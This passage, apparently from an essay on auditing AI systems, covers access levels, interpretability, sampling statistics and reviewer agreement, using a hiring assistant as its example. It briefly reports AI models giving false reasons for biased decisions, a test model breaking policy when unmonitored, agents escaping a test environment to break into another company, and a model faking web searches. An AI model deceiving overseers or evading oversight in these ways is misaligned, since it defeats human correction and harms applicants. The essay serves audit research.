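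An auditor can ask the assistant why it rejected someone, but the fluent answer it gives is another output and may not match the computation behind the rejection. Many models also write out their reasoning before they decide, but in Karvonen and Marks's tests this reasoning gave no sign of the bias. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that differed by race and sex. A careful reader could have checked each rejection and found nothing to object to, because the pattern was visible only in the totals.

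Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An auditor who relies on what models write about themselves will probably see less with each generation.

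### White-box access

With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the parameters and activations, train the model further, and calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would alter the output. Grey-box access gives the auditor only some of this information, such as the probability the model gave to each word.

Auditors can use white-box access in some ways without understanding the model. They can use gradients to search for inputs that make the system fail, which is usually much faster than trial and error. They can also train the model further to expose abilities that a safety measure has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safeguards. A vendor that plans to adapt a rented model to its own product should want to know whether doing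 so could accidentally undo the model's safeguards.

With interpretability tools, an auditor can go further and try to work out what the activations represent. This can sometimes answer questions that outputs can't. Karvonen and Marks found that models treated anonymous résumés differently depending on whether they mentioned a historically black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models might have been reacting to race, prestige or region. To find out, the researchers averaged the activations for each racial group in a separate set of texts, then subtracted one average from the other to get a "direction" associated with race. They moved each résumé's activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gap between colleges shrank significantly, so race was probably a large part of the cause. Similar edits for race and sex reduced every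 gap they tested to below 2.5%, and most to below 1%.

In that case the experimenters already knew which bias they were looking for. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested tools on rules that the investigator had to discover. They trained 720 versions of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, with each rule using one to four of ten pieces of information. Some versions gave the true reason for their decisions, some confidently gave a false reason, and some had no training in giving reasons. In one illustration, a model breaks a safety policy when oversight is low and logging is off, but gives the user's trust score as its reason. The investigator, an AI agent, saw ten decisions, sometimes with one interpretability tool's results, and had to predict the rest.

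When the model gave its true reason, asking for it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the reason was false or missing, methods based on gradients improved the agent's accuracy by three to five percentage points. Several better-known tools gave no reliable benefit, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and circuit tracing, which follows how those features influence one another. Zhong and colleagues chose simple rules and a small model, and they infer that tools that struggle under these easy conditions are unlikely to succeed in real audits.

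A tool can also mislead. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in clinical models. All three white-box tools helped it find biases about race, but steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction and comparing the replies) made it worse at finding biases about age. Lie detectors have a similar problem. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on the activations of four large language models instructed to lie. Given a lie and an honest reply, the best-equipped probes picked out the lie 99% of the time. The figure fell to 67% on kinds of lie that were absent from their training, and was close to chance for one kind, which matters because an auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to expect.

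The tools are still improving. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. An auditor might use it to see whether "pregnancy" appears while the assistant ranks someone with a career break. Its appearance would be a good lead but wouldn't prove that the concept affected the ranking.

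Some leading interpretability teams no longer aim mainly to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now investigates particular incidents and tries to catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning. An auditor can use these methods to investigate a suspicion, but clearing a model is harder. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, as hoping that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

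Casper and colleagues are more hopeful about reassuring results. They imagine an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, they argue, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. The argument is good, but it would seldom help with the hiring assistant, because a language model that reads "her nursing degree" will almost certainly represent the applicant's sex. The auditor would still have to find out what the model does with that information.

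### Outside-the-box access

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, source code, internal test results, incident reports and records of decisions. These materials can establish facts that testing the model cannot, such as whether the vendor knew about a disparity before launch. They can also reveal the causes of problems. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for example, found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group rated the example answers used in training can test for that group's prejudices.

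Documents are weaker evidence of how a system behaves, because they go out of date as quickly as audit findings do. An auditor may therefore need black-box tests to check whether the system still matches its documents.

An auditor can also be given too many documents to read. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. At two minutes each, a million documents would take one reader about eighteen years of full-time work, whereas an engineer might need a minute to name the three that matter, and staff also know about decisions that nobody wrote down.

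Chiodo probably overstates his point when he equates a million documents with nothing. Software can search them, and without records an auditor can't catch an employee who misremembers or lies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have both records and interviews, using the interviews to verify the records and explore whatever they cover badly. But Chiodo's point is still serious for any company that answers a request for access by handing over files in bulk.

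### Systems that nobody can open completely

Each of the three companies behind the hiring assistant sees only part of it. The developer can inspect the model but may never see an application. The vendor knows its instructions and software but usually can't inspect the model. The employer sees the rankings and the people it hires. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that no single actor can see all of a complex AI system, and that outsiders often see behaviour that doesn't appear in a company's controlled tests.

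Faults can arise between parts that work properly on their own. Suppose the vendor's software converts each résumé to plain text and drops the right-hand column of two-column layouts. A nurse who lists her registration in that column then appears unqualified. The model sensibly ranks the text it receives, so an audit of the model alone would find no fault. A black-box test of the whole assistant could reveal that two-column résumés do badly, but an auditor would need to see the text passed between the components to find the cause.

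Aviation has had dedicated audits of how components work together since the 1960s. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for an equivalent in AI. From 4,259 documents they found 58 that treated system integration as central to an audit, and nearly two-thirds of those proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Only about a quarter discussed involving outside vendors directly. Audits of products built on general-purpose models usually examined either the model or the finished product, and the companies responsible for each rarely worked together to trace a problem through both.

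Even a cooperative client may be unable to give auditors access to its whole system. AstraZeneca cooperated with its ethics-based audit, but according to Davis and colleagues, outside partners had supplied some of its training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. An audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics covered only one product because the auditors couldn't get access to other tools. Diakopoulos concludes that rights of access may have to extend to several companies. For the hiring assistant, the employer would have to write these rights into its contract with the vendor, and the vendor into its contract with the developer, though a small vendor may not have the bargaining power to do so.

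### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers have real reasons to refuse access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's architecture. Auditors sometimes need a version of the model without safeguards, which a malicious auditor could use to plan a cyberattack. Auditors who work for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another. Audits of hiring systems also raise a privacy problem, because the logs describe the careers, and sometimes the illnesses, of people who never agreed to let an auditor read them.

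Technical measures can reduce these risks. The developer can run the auditor's analyses on its own servers and return only the results, so the parameters never leave. Casper and colleagues also describe a scheme in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, can in principle let the two sides run an evaluation without exposing the model or the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

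Physical and legal safeguards are more familiar. Auditors can work at the developer's offices on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements with penalties for leaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and companies negotiating a merger let separate "clean teams" read secrets that the people making commercial decisions must not see. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because AI companies often hire from one another. These precedents make refusing all access hard to justify, although no arrangement removes the risk of leaks.

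An auditor may also be able to ask for less access. In Goyal and colleagues' tests on lies of a familiar kind, most of the benefit of seeing activations came from the single layer closest to the output. On average, a probe with that layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no activations. A developer might share one layer's activations even if it wouldn't share the whole model. Someone would have to check that this result held for the model being audited, since for one of the four models tested, the probe kept improving as it saw deeper layers.

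On-site access guarantees little if its terms are too restrictive. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

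Redaction will probably remain a source of conflict. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already "lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too harsh for security details, which could help an attacker. "Proprietary" is the more worrying category, because it could cover nearly everything a company does, and the company has an interest in reading it broadly.

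The law doesn't yet settle how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, as in financial auditing, auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This might penalize the wrong company, since an employer could fail its audit because an AI developer it has no direct contract with wouldn't answer a question.

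## How many cases a human audit must read

Auditors with full access to the hiring assistant's records still have to choose which of its million daily exchanges to read. Software can calculate an impact ratio from the whole log, but auditors have to sample for criteria that need a reader's judgement, such as whether an answer was respectful. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each exchange reads 12 an hour, or 21,600 in a working year of 1,800 hours, which is how many the assistant produces in about half an hour.

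### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of the exchanges break a criterion, and a reviewer reads n exchanges picked at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the assistant breaks the criterion once in 1,000 exchanges, it commits about 1,000 violations a day. A reviewer who reads 100 exchanges has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 exchanges and 95% with 3,000.

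If auditors read n exchanges and find no violations, they can ask how high the violation rate p would have to be for that result to have only a 5% chance. To find it, they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the violation rate. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement.

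For the hiring assistant, 3,000 clean exchanges put the upper bound on the violation rate at 1 in 1,000. An auditor could spend 250 hours reading, find nothing wrong, and still be unable to rule out 1,000 violations a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, which could still mean up to ten violations a day, takes about 300,000 clean exchanges, or 25,000 hours of reading (14 person-years).

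That budget is also enough only if the auditor finds no violations. One violation among the 300,000 exchanges would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 100,000, and the auditor would need to read about 470,000 exchanges in total, with no further violations, to bring it back to 1 in 100,000. Even a system that meets the standard can easily produce a violation in the sample. If the true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, 300,000 exchanges will contain 1.5 violations on average, and the chance of finding none is only 22%.

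The bound on the error rate depends almost entirely on the number of cases read, rather than their share of the total. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer whose output grows from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the share that people review falls from 10% to 5%. Reviewers then read 250 cases instead of 100, so finding no errors in a week puts the bound at 1.2% instead of 3%. The insurer knows its error rate more precisely, though the article treats the change as a weakening of the check. But 1.2% of 5,000 is 60 bad decisions, compared with 30 before, so the insurer could still be harming twice as many people.

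Violation rates this low are realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The last two columns apply the detection formula to some of those rates.

| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 replies | Replies to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Hours at five minutes each |
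| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating as true something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 322.3 | 930 | 77 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 4,700 | 390 |
| Disallowed graphic violence | 13.7 | 22,000 | 1,800 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 81,000 | 6,700 |

Another AI model graded about 700,000 conversations, which would have taken people 32 person-years. Even so, Williams and colleagues could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 0.003%, because they wanted at least ten examples before counting on their method to recognise a new type. They also concede that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million, and the hiring assistant handles ten million exchanges in ten days.

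A count of zero violations is only as reliable as the search that produced it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation. If the reviewer misses half of them, the upper bound on the violation rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

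### Comparing groups

An auditor who compares two groups needs enough cases to tell a real gap from chance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for this. With groups of equal size and selection rates a and b, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 1.96 comes from a significance level of 5%, which is the risk of reporting a gap where none exists. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

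If the assistant selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 people per group. If it selects 5% of men and 4% of women, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0859/0.0001, or about 6,740 per group. The gap between the selection rates is a tenth as large, but the random variation has shrunk much less. So an unfair ratio is hardest to establish at employers who reject nearly everyone, where a small bias decides who gets one of the few places.

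A statistically significant gap may not be enough to determine whether a system meets a threshold. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women advanced. The gap is significant, but the 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.62 to 0.91, which includes the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The auditor can therefore be fairly sure that women do worse, but not whether the assistant would fail the four-fifths rule in the long run.

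These comparisons need applicants, but they need someone to read each case only if the criterion calls for judgement. An auditor might want to know whether the assistant gives women improper answers twice as often as it gives them to men, say in 2 exchanges per 1,000 instead of 1. By the formula, the auditor would need 23,500 exchanges per group, and reading them would take about 3,900 hours.

The shortage gets worse when an auditor looks at combinations of characteristics, such as disabled women over fifty. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 groups. At 385 people each, that would be 30,800 applicants if the groups were the same size. If the rarest group makes up 0.5% of applicants, a random sample would need 77,000 people to include 385 of its members. Testing 80 groups at the 5% level would also produce about four false alarms even if the system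 were fair. The standard correction is to divide the 5% by 80, which raises the requirement from 385 to about 890 people per group.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call the point at which a group becomes too small to test a "resolution limit". They calculate that if a system rejects 90% of everyone, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, for the difference to be statistically significant. As a rough check, 35 people who each had a 90% chance of rejection would all be rejected by chance 2.5% of the time (0.9^35), which is the usual cut-off for one side of a 5% test. If the assistant rejected all 20 applicants from a small group, no significance test at that level could distinguish this from chance.

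Real datasets have far fewer cases than such an audit needs. *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness audit of models that predict patients' risks, found that detecting a five-point gap in its fairness measure takes many thousands of patients per group. In its simulations, the chance of detecting a gap that size was 73% with 8,000 patients per group and 88% with 12,000. The median group in its data had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

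Finding no significant gap for a small group doesn't show that the system treats it fairly. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a fairness score that counts only the part of a group's gap that is too large to put down to chance. A small group can therefore score zero either because the system treats it fairly or because it has too few members to tell. An auditor should report such a group as unresolved, and could look instead at how the organisation makes its decisions. An auditor who can submit realistic made-up applications can also avoid the problem by writing as many as they like for each group.

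### Making a sample go further

Stratified sampling means drawing a set number of cases from each part of the population. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's exchanges are about disability. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 of them, and if those were all clean, the rule of three would put the upper bound for that topic at 5%. If an auditor instead took 1,500 from the disability exchanges and 1,500 from the rest, and all were clean, the bound would be 0.2% for each group. The bound for the other exchanges doubles from 0.1%, which seems a good trade. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient comparison takes more cases from the group whose results vary more, so equal shares are not always best.

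In risk-based sampling, auditors read the exchanges most likely to contain a violation. Suppose ten of the day's million exchanges break the rule against asking about health, and a keyword filter picks out 10,000 exchanges that include nine of the ten. An auditor needs to read about 3,300 of the filtered exchanges for a 95% chance of seeing a violation, nearly 99% fewer than without the filter.

Filtering exchanges by keyword works well for finding violations but badly for ruling them out. To claim that the assistant breaks the rule only ten times a day, the auditor must know that the other 990,000 exchanges contain just one violation. The auditor infers this from the belief that the filter catches nine out of ten violations, which nobody can check without reading a great many of the exchanges it passed over. A violation such as "Will you manage the stairs?" might contain none of the filter's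 keywords.

Auditors can measure a rate from a deliberately skewed sample if they know exactly how they skewed it. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some ten million random tests, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, looked for a way to use fewer. They generated around 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems by changing names and numbers, and found that failures clustered. In one problem, 82% of a model's errors came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. Their method repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the values that cause errors, then gives each error less weight the more its variant was over-sampled. In the best case this cut the number of tests by a factor of 156. However, the models in these experiments failed at rates nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and a computer could check every answer.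 The method also requires a list of the possible inputs and their natural frequencies, which nobody has for exchanges with job applicants.

### Adaptive audits

Human auditors seldom keep to a sample fixed in advance. They might read a few exchanges, notice something odd about the answers to part-time applicants, read more of those, and stop when they are convinced. This is sensible, but it invalidates ordinary significance tests. An auditor who repeats the test after every case and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one, even if the system is faultless.

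Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, turn the audit into a series of bets. "Anytime-valid" means that the limit on false alarms holds no matter when the auditor stops. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the system performs well enough for every sizeable group of cases. At each step, they choose a group on which they suspect the system performs poorly, draw a random case from it and have somebody mark the system's answer right or wrong.

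Suppose the claim is that accuracy is at least 85% in every group, and the auditor bets a stake of 1 that it is 50% in one of them. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.15, or 3.33, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.85, or 0.59. If the group's accuracy is 85%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 3.33 + 0.85 × 0.59, which is 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. The stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however the auditor picks cases and whenever they stop. If the group's accuracy is 50%, ten cases will contain five wrong answers on average. That result would turn the stake into about 29, and the auditor could report a failure.

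Passing a system is harder. The auditor first sets the number of cases within which they expect to find a failing group, if there is one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can do better than chance at passing the system before the auditor has read that many cases. After that, the auditor switches to betting that the groups they pick meet the standard. If these bets succeed, the system passes this auditor's search, but this shows that every group meets the standard only if the auditor's method would eventually find any group that doesn't.

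In one experiment, the researchers simulated a system that was bad at chemistry and had software auditors test it on science questions. An auditor that knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases. Auditors that learned from earlier answers needed more cases, but did much better than those that spread their tests evenly across subjects, which often passed the flawed system. The second experiment used a real program that extracts facts about patients' housing, drug use and other needs from clinical notes. Its output matched human experts' judgments 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor that learned from earlier answers concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were.

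This is probably the best available justification for the way experienced auditors already work, although the experiments used no human auditors. It also applies only to sufficiently large faults. In the experiments, a failing group had to make up at least 5% of cases and have an accuracy below 83% or 85%. Betting doesn't reduce the number of cases needed to rule out rare violations. If an auditor wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 and stakes everything on seeing no violations, each clean exchange multiplies the stake by 1/0.99999. The stake reaches 20 times its starting value after about 300,000 exchanges, the same number the rule of three gives.

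### Forecasting what the sample missed

Some researchers try to estimate the rate of violations too rare to appear in a sample. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets a safe answer once may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a dangerous answer to each question in a small test set, then used the ten highest probabilities to project the highest in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

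A forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten is useful to a developer deciding whether to investigate, but it would make a poor audit finding, because 100 predicted violations could turn out to be 10 or 1,000. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same population as the real ones. In most of these experiments, the researchers read the model's probabilities for particular words, which an auditor with black-box access usually can't do.

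*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's outputs alone. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, then 1 in 1,000 prompts produces an extremely long answer. At each stage, the search continues from the worst prompts found so far. The researchers used as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models produce runaway answers. But they generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how common the behaviour is in real use. The method also needs a scale that shows how close an answer is to a violation. Length works for runaway answers, but it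 isn't obvious how to measure how close an answer is to insulting an applicant.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of training a model to produce realistic examples of another model's rare misbehaviour. No earlier method did better than collecting real examples by ordinary sampling and training on them.

### What makes a sample worth less

An audit finding applies to the version of the assistant that produced the sample. Williams and colleagues measured the rate of hateful content in live traffic at 11.4 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. An auditor who relied on the GPT-5 figure after the update to GPT-5.1 would have reported about a third of the true rate. The data for GPT-5.1 cover only four weeks before those for GPT-5.2 begin. Reading 300,000 exchanges in that time would take about 170 full-time reviewers.

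Updates also prevent an auditor from building up evidence over time. One full-time reviewer who found nothing all year could lower the bound to about 1 in 7,200 if the assistant never changed. If the vendor updated it every month, the reviewer would read only 1,800 exchanges from each version and could not lower the bound past 1 in 600.

Before release, OpenAI's researchers tried to reduce this problem by having the new model write new replies to real conversations with the old one. Among behaviours whose rate later changed by at least half, they correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In one case, they badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. The forecasts give auditors an early idea of where to look, but human auditors would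 still have to read the new replies.

Users also change. In the OpenAI data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than they did from one model to the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. A sample of the hiring assistant's exchanges from June, when graduates apply, may not represent its exchanges in January well.

Some exchanges never get into the sample. The OpenAI study left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts and all use through other companies' software. These exclusions are reasonable, but they would entirely omit a hiring assistant that runs inside a vendor's product and reads attached résumés. The rule of three applies only to the records the auditor sampled from. If the vendor fails to log 1% of exchanges, a clean sample provides no evidence about those 10,000 exchanges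 a day.

The formulas also assume that cases are independent, which fails for AI agents because they carry out tasks over many steps. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent's run can include hundreds of actions that depend on or change things outside the conversation. Suppose the assistant becomes an agent that searches for candidates, emails them and books interviews, and a reviewer reads 3,000 steps from 30 runs. If an early mistake tends to spoil the later steps, the sample is effectively 30 cases, and the upper bound is 10% of runs instead of 0.1% of steps. The auditor should then sample whole runs, which are slow to read. At one minute a step, a 300-step run takes five hours, and 3,000 runs would take 15,000 hours.

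### "Financial auditors sample too"

Financial auditors also check a small fraction of a company's transactions, and investors trust the result, as people often point out in reply to these numbers. The mathematics is the same, but the conditions that let a financial auditor manage with a small sample are different in AI audits.

Materiality is the main reason a financial auditor can rely on a small sample. The auditor gives an opinion only on whether the accounts contain errors large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Suppose a company reports revenue of £100 million and the auditor treats errors totalling less than £1 million, or 1%, as immaterial. The auditor can select individual pounds at random and check the transactions they belong to, and about 300 clean selections are enough. If an auditor read 300 of the hiring assistant's cases and found no violations, there could still be 10,000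 violations a day.

Materiality can be applied to some criteria. An employer could reasonably decide that up to 1% of answers may be curt, and an auditor could check this in 25 hours if none of the answers they read were curt. But materiality is poorly suited to serious wrongs against individuals. Investors care about the total, in which an overstated invoice can offset an understated one, whereas a nurse whom the assistant wrongly rejects gains nothing when it wrongly advances somebody else.

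Financial auditors can also see in advance which transactions matter most. A few large contracts may account for most of a company's revenue, so the auditor can check all of them and sample the rest. Exchanges with applicants have no amount attached, so an auditor often can't tell a trivial one from a disastrous one before reading it. Accounts also describe a year that has ended, while an employer buying an audited assistant mostly wants to know how it will behave next year.

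Testing internal controls carries over better from financial audits to AI audits. Internal controls are a company's own safeguards against error, such as requiring a second person to approve each large payment. If the auditor finds that a safeguard works, they can check fewer transactions. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends the same approach for AI, with auditors examining who may override the system, how often they do so, and what happens when performance gets worse.

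Testing a filter separately from the language model could greatly reduce the number of cases an auditor must read. Suppose the vendor puts a filter between the model and the applicants. An auditor reads 3,000 unfiltered replies and finds no violations, so the model's violation rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The auditor then feeds the filter 300 invented violations and it blocks all of them, so it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. If both bounds hold, fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies should violate the criterion and still reach an applicant. This takes 3,300 readings instead of 300,000, although confidence that both bounds hold is nearer 90% than 95%.

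The calculation assumes that the filter catches the model's real violations as reliably as it catches invented ones. A filter built on the same language model as the assistant may well miss the subtle violations that the model is most likely to produce. Companies guard against a similar problem by having one person enter an invoice and another approve it. The auditor could test the filter on real violations, but finding a few hundred examples of a violation that occurs in 1 in 1,000 cases would require reading several hundred thousand cases.

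Control over updates is easier to audit. For every change the vendor made in the past year, the auditor can check whether anyone repeated the tests before it went live. The vendor may have made only a few dozen changes, so the auditor can read the record of each one.

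## How reliably people judge the cases they read

The sample sizes given so far are based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every violation they read and never flag a clean exchange. Reviewers make both kinds of error, so an auditor should measure the share of violations they miss and the share of clean exchanges they wrongly flag.

When violations are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the reviewer wrongly flags only a small share of clean exchanges. Suppose the hiring assistant's million daily exchanges contain ten violations, and a tireless reviewer reads them all, catching 90% of violations and wrongly flagging 1% of clean exchanges. The reviewer flags nine real violations and about 10,000 clean exchanges. Fewer than one in a thousand flags is correct, even though the reviewer judged 99% of the exchanges correctly.

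An auditor who knows both of a reviewer's error rates can correct for them, but only when violations are fairly common. The true violation rate is the share flagged minus the false-flag rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. If a reviewer with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-flag rate flags 10% of answers as curt, the true share is (10 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 10.1%. The correction is useless when there are only ten violations in a million exchanges a day. If the auditor believes the false-flag rate is 1% and it is really 1.1%, the reviewer wrongly flags about 1,000 more exchanges a day than the auditor expects, a hundred times the number of violations.

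### Cohen's kappa

Measuring these error rates requires cases with known answers. A criterion such as respectfulness may have no answer key, so auditors often check whether two reviewers agree. Raw agreement is misleading because two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time, whatever they read.

Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of the same 100 exchanges, and five of their flags coincide. They both pass 85 exchanges, so they agree on 90%. But if each had flagged 10% at random, they would have both flagged 1% and both passed 81%, and so agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

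kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, and these reviewers fall below it. When violations are rarer, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree on almost every exchange. For example, if two reviewers each flag ten of 10,000 exchanges but never the same one, they agree on 99.8% and kappa is slightly below zero.

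Two reviewers can have a high kappa and both be wrong, for example if they learned the criterion from the same mistaken trainer.

### How much people agree about harm and policy

Reviewers can often disagree about whether an AI agent complied with a policy, even when the rules are fairly concrete. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people read 120 transcripts of AI agents handling airline bookings and retail orders, along with the policy each agent was supposed to follow. At first they agreed on 65% of compliance verdicts. They then met, decided to judge only the final outcome, and repeated the task. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31, because both reviewers were now saying "compliant" more often and would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. They agreed more on whether the agent had handled the customer's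 request correctly, with a kappa of 0.69.

People seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators judged whether a model's response was an instance of one particular violation from a rubric. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89% of 90 responses, with a kappa of 0.76. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of model outputs on a five-point scale and reached 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle many raters. Agreement is lower on harder cases. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators reached a kappa of 0.55 on borderline prompts, which the researchers had drawn from the mistakes of a strong safety classifier.

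Agreement also depends on the system under review. Annotators for *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found it fairly clear whether GPT-4o's outputs were harmful, but their judgements of GPT-5 and several Claude Sonnet models varied more. An auditor therefore can't assume that a kappa measured on last year's model, or on a training set of easy examples, applies to the current cases.

Longer rules help people judge consistently only up to a point. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave three annotators detailed definitions, with the one for harassment alone running to over 300 lines. The annotators failed to reach a unanimous verdict on 23 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, 43 for harassment and 301 for non-violent crime. They made mistakes such as filing a conversation under a neighbouring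 category, like financial harm, and so not marking it as non-violent crime, or flagging a death threat without applying the rule that it needs an identifiable target. Berlin and Swanda's explanation is that nobody can hold a document of that length in mind, so people fall back on intuition. Three language models given the same definitions disagreed less often (14, 38 and 84 per 1,000), but models can also agree on a wrong answer.

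### When disagreement isn't error

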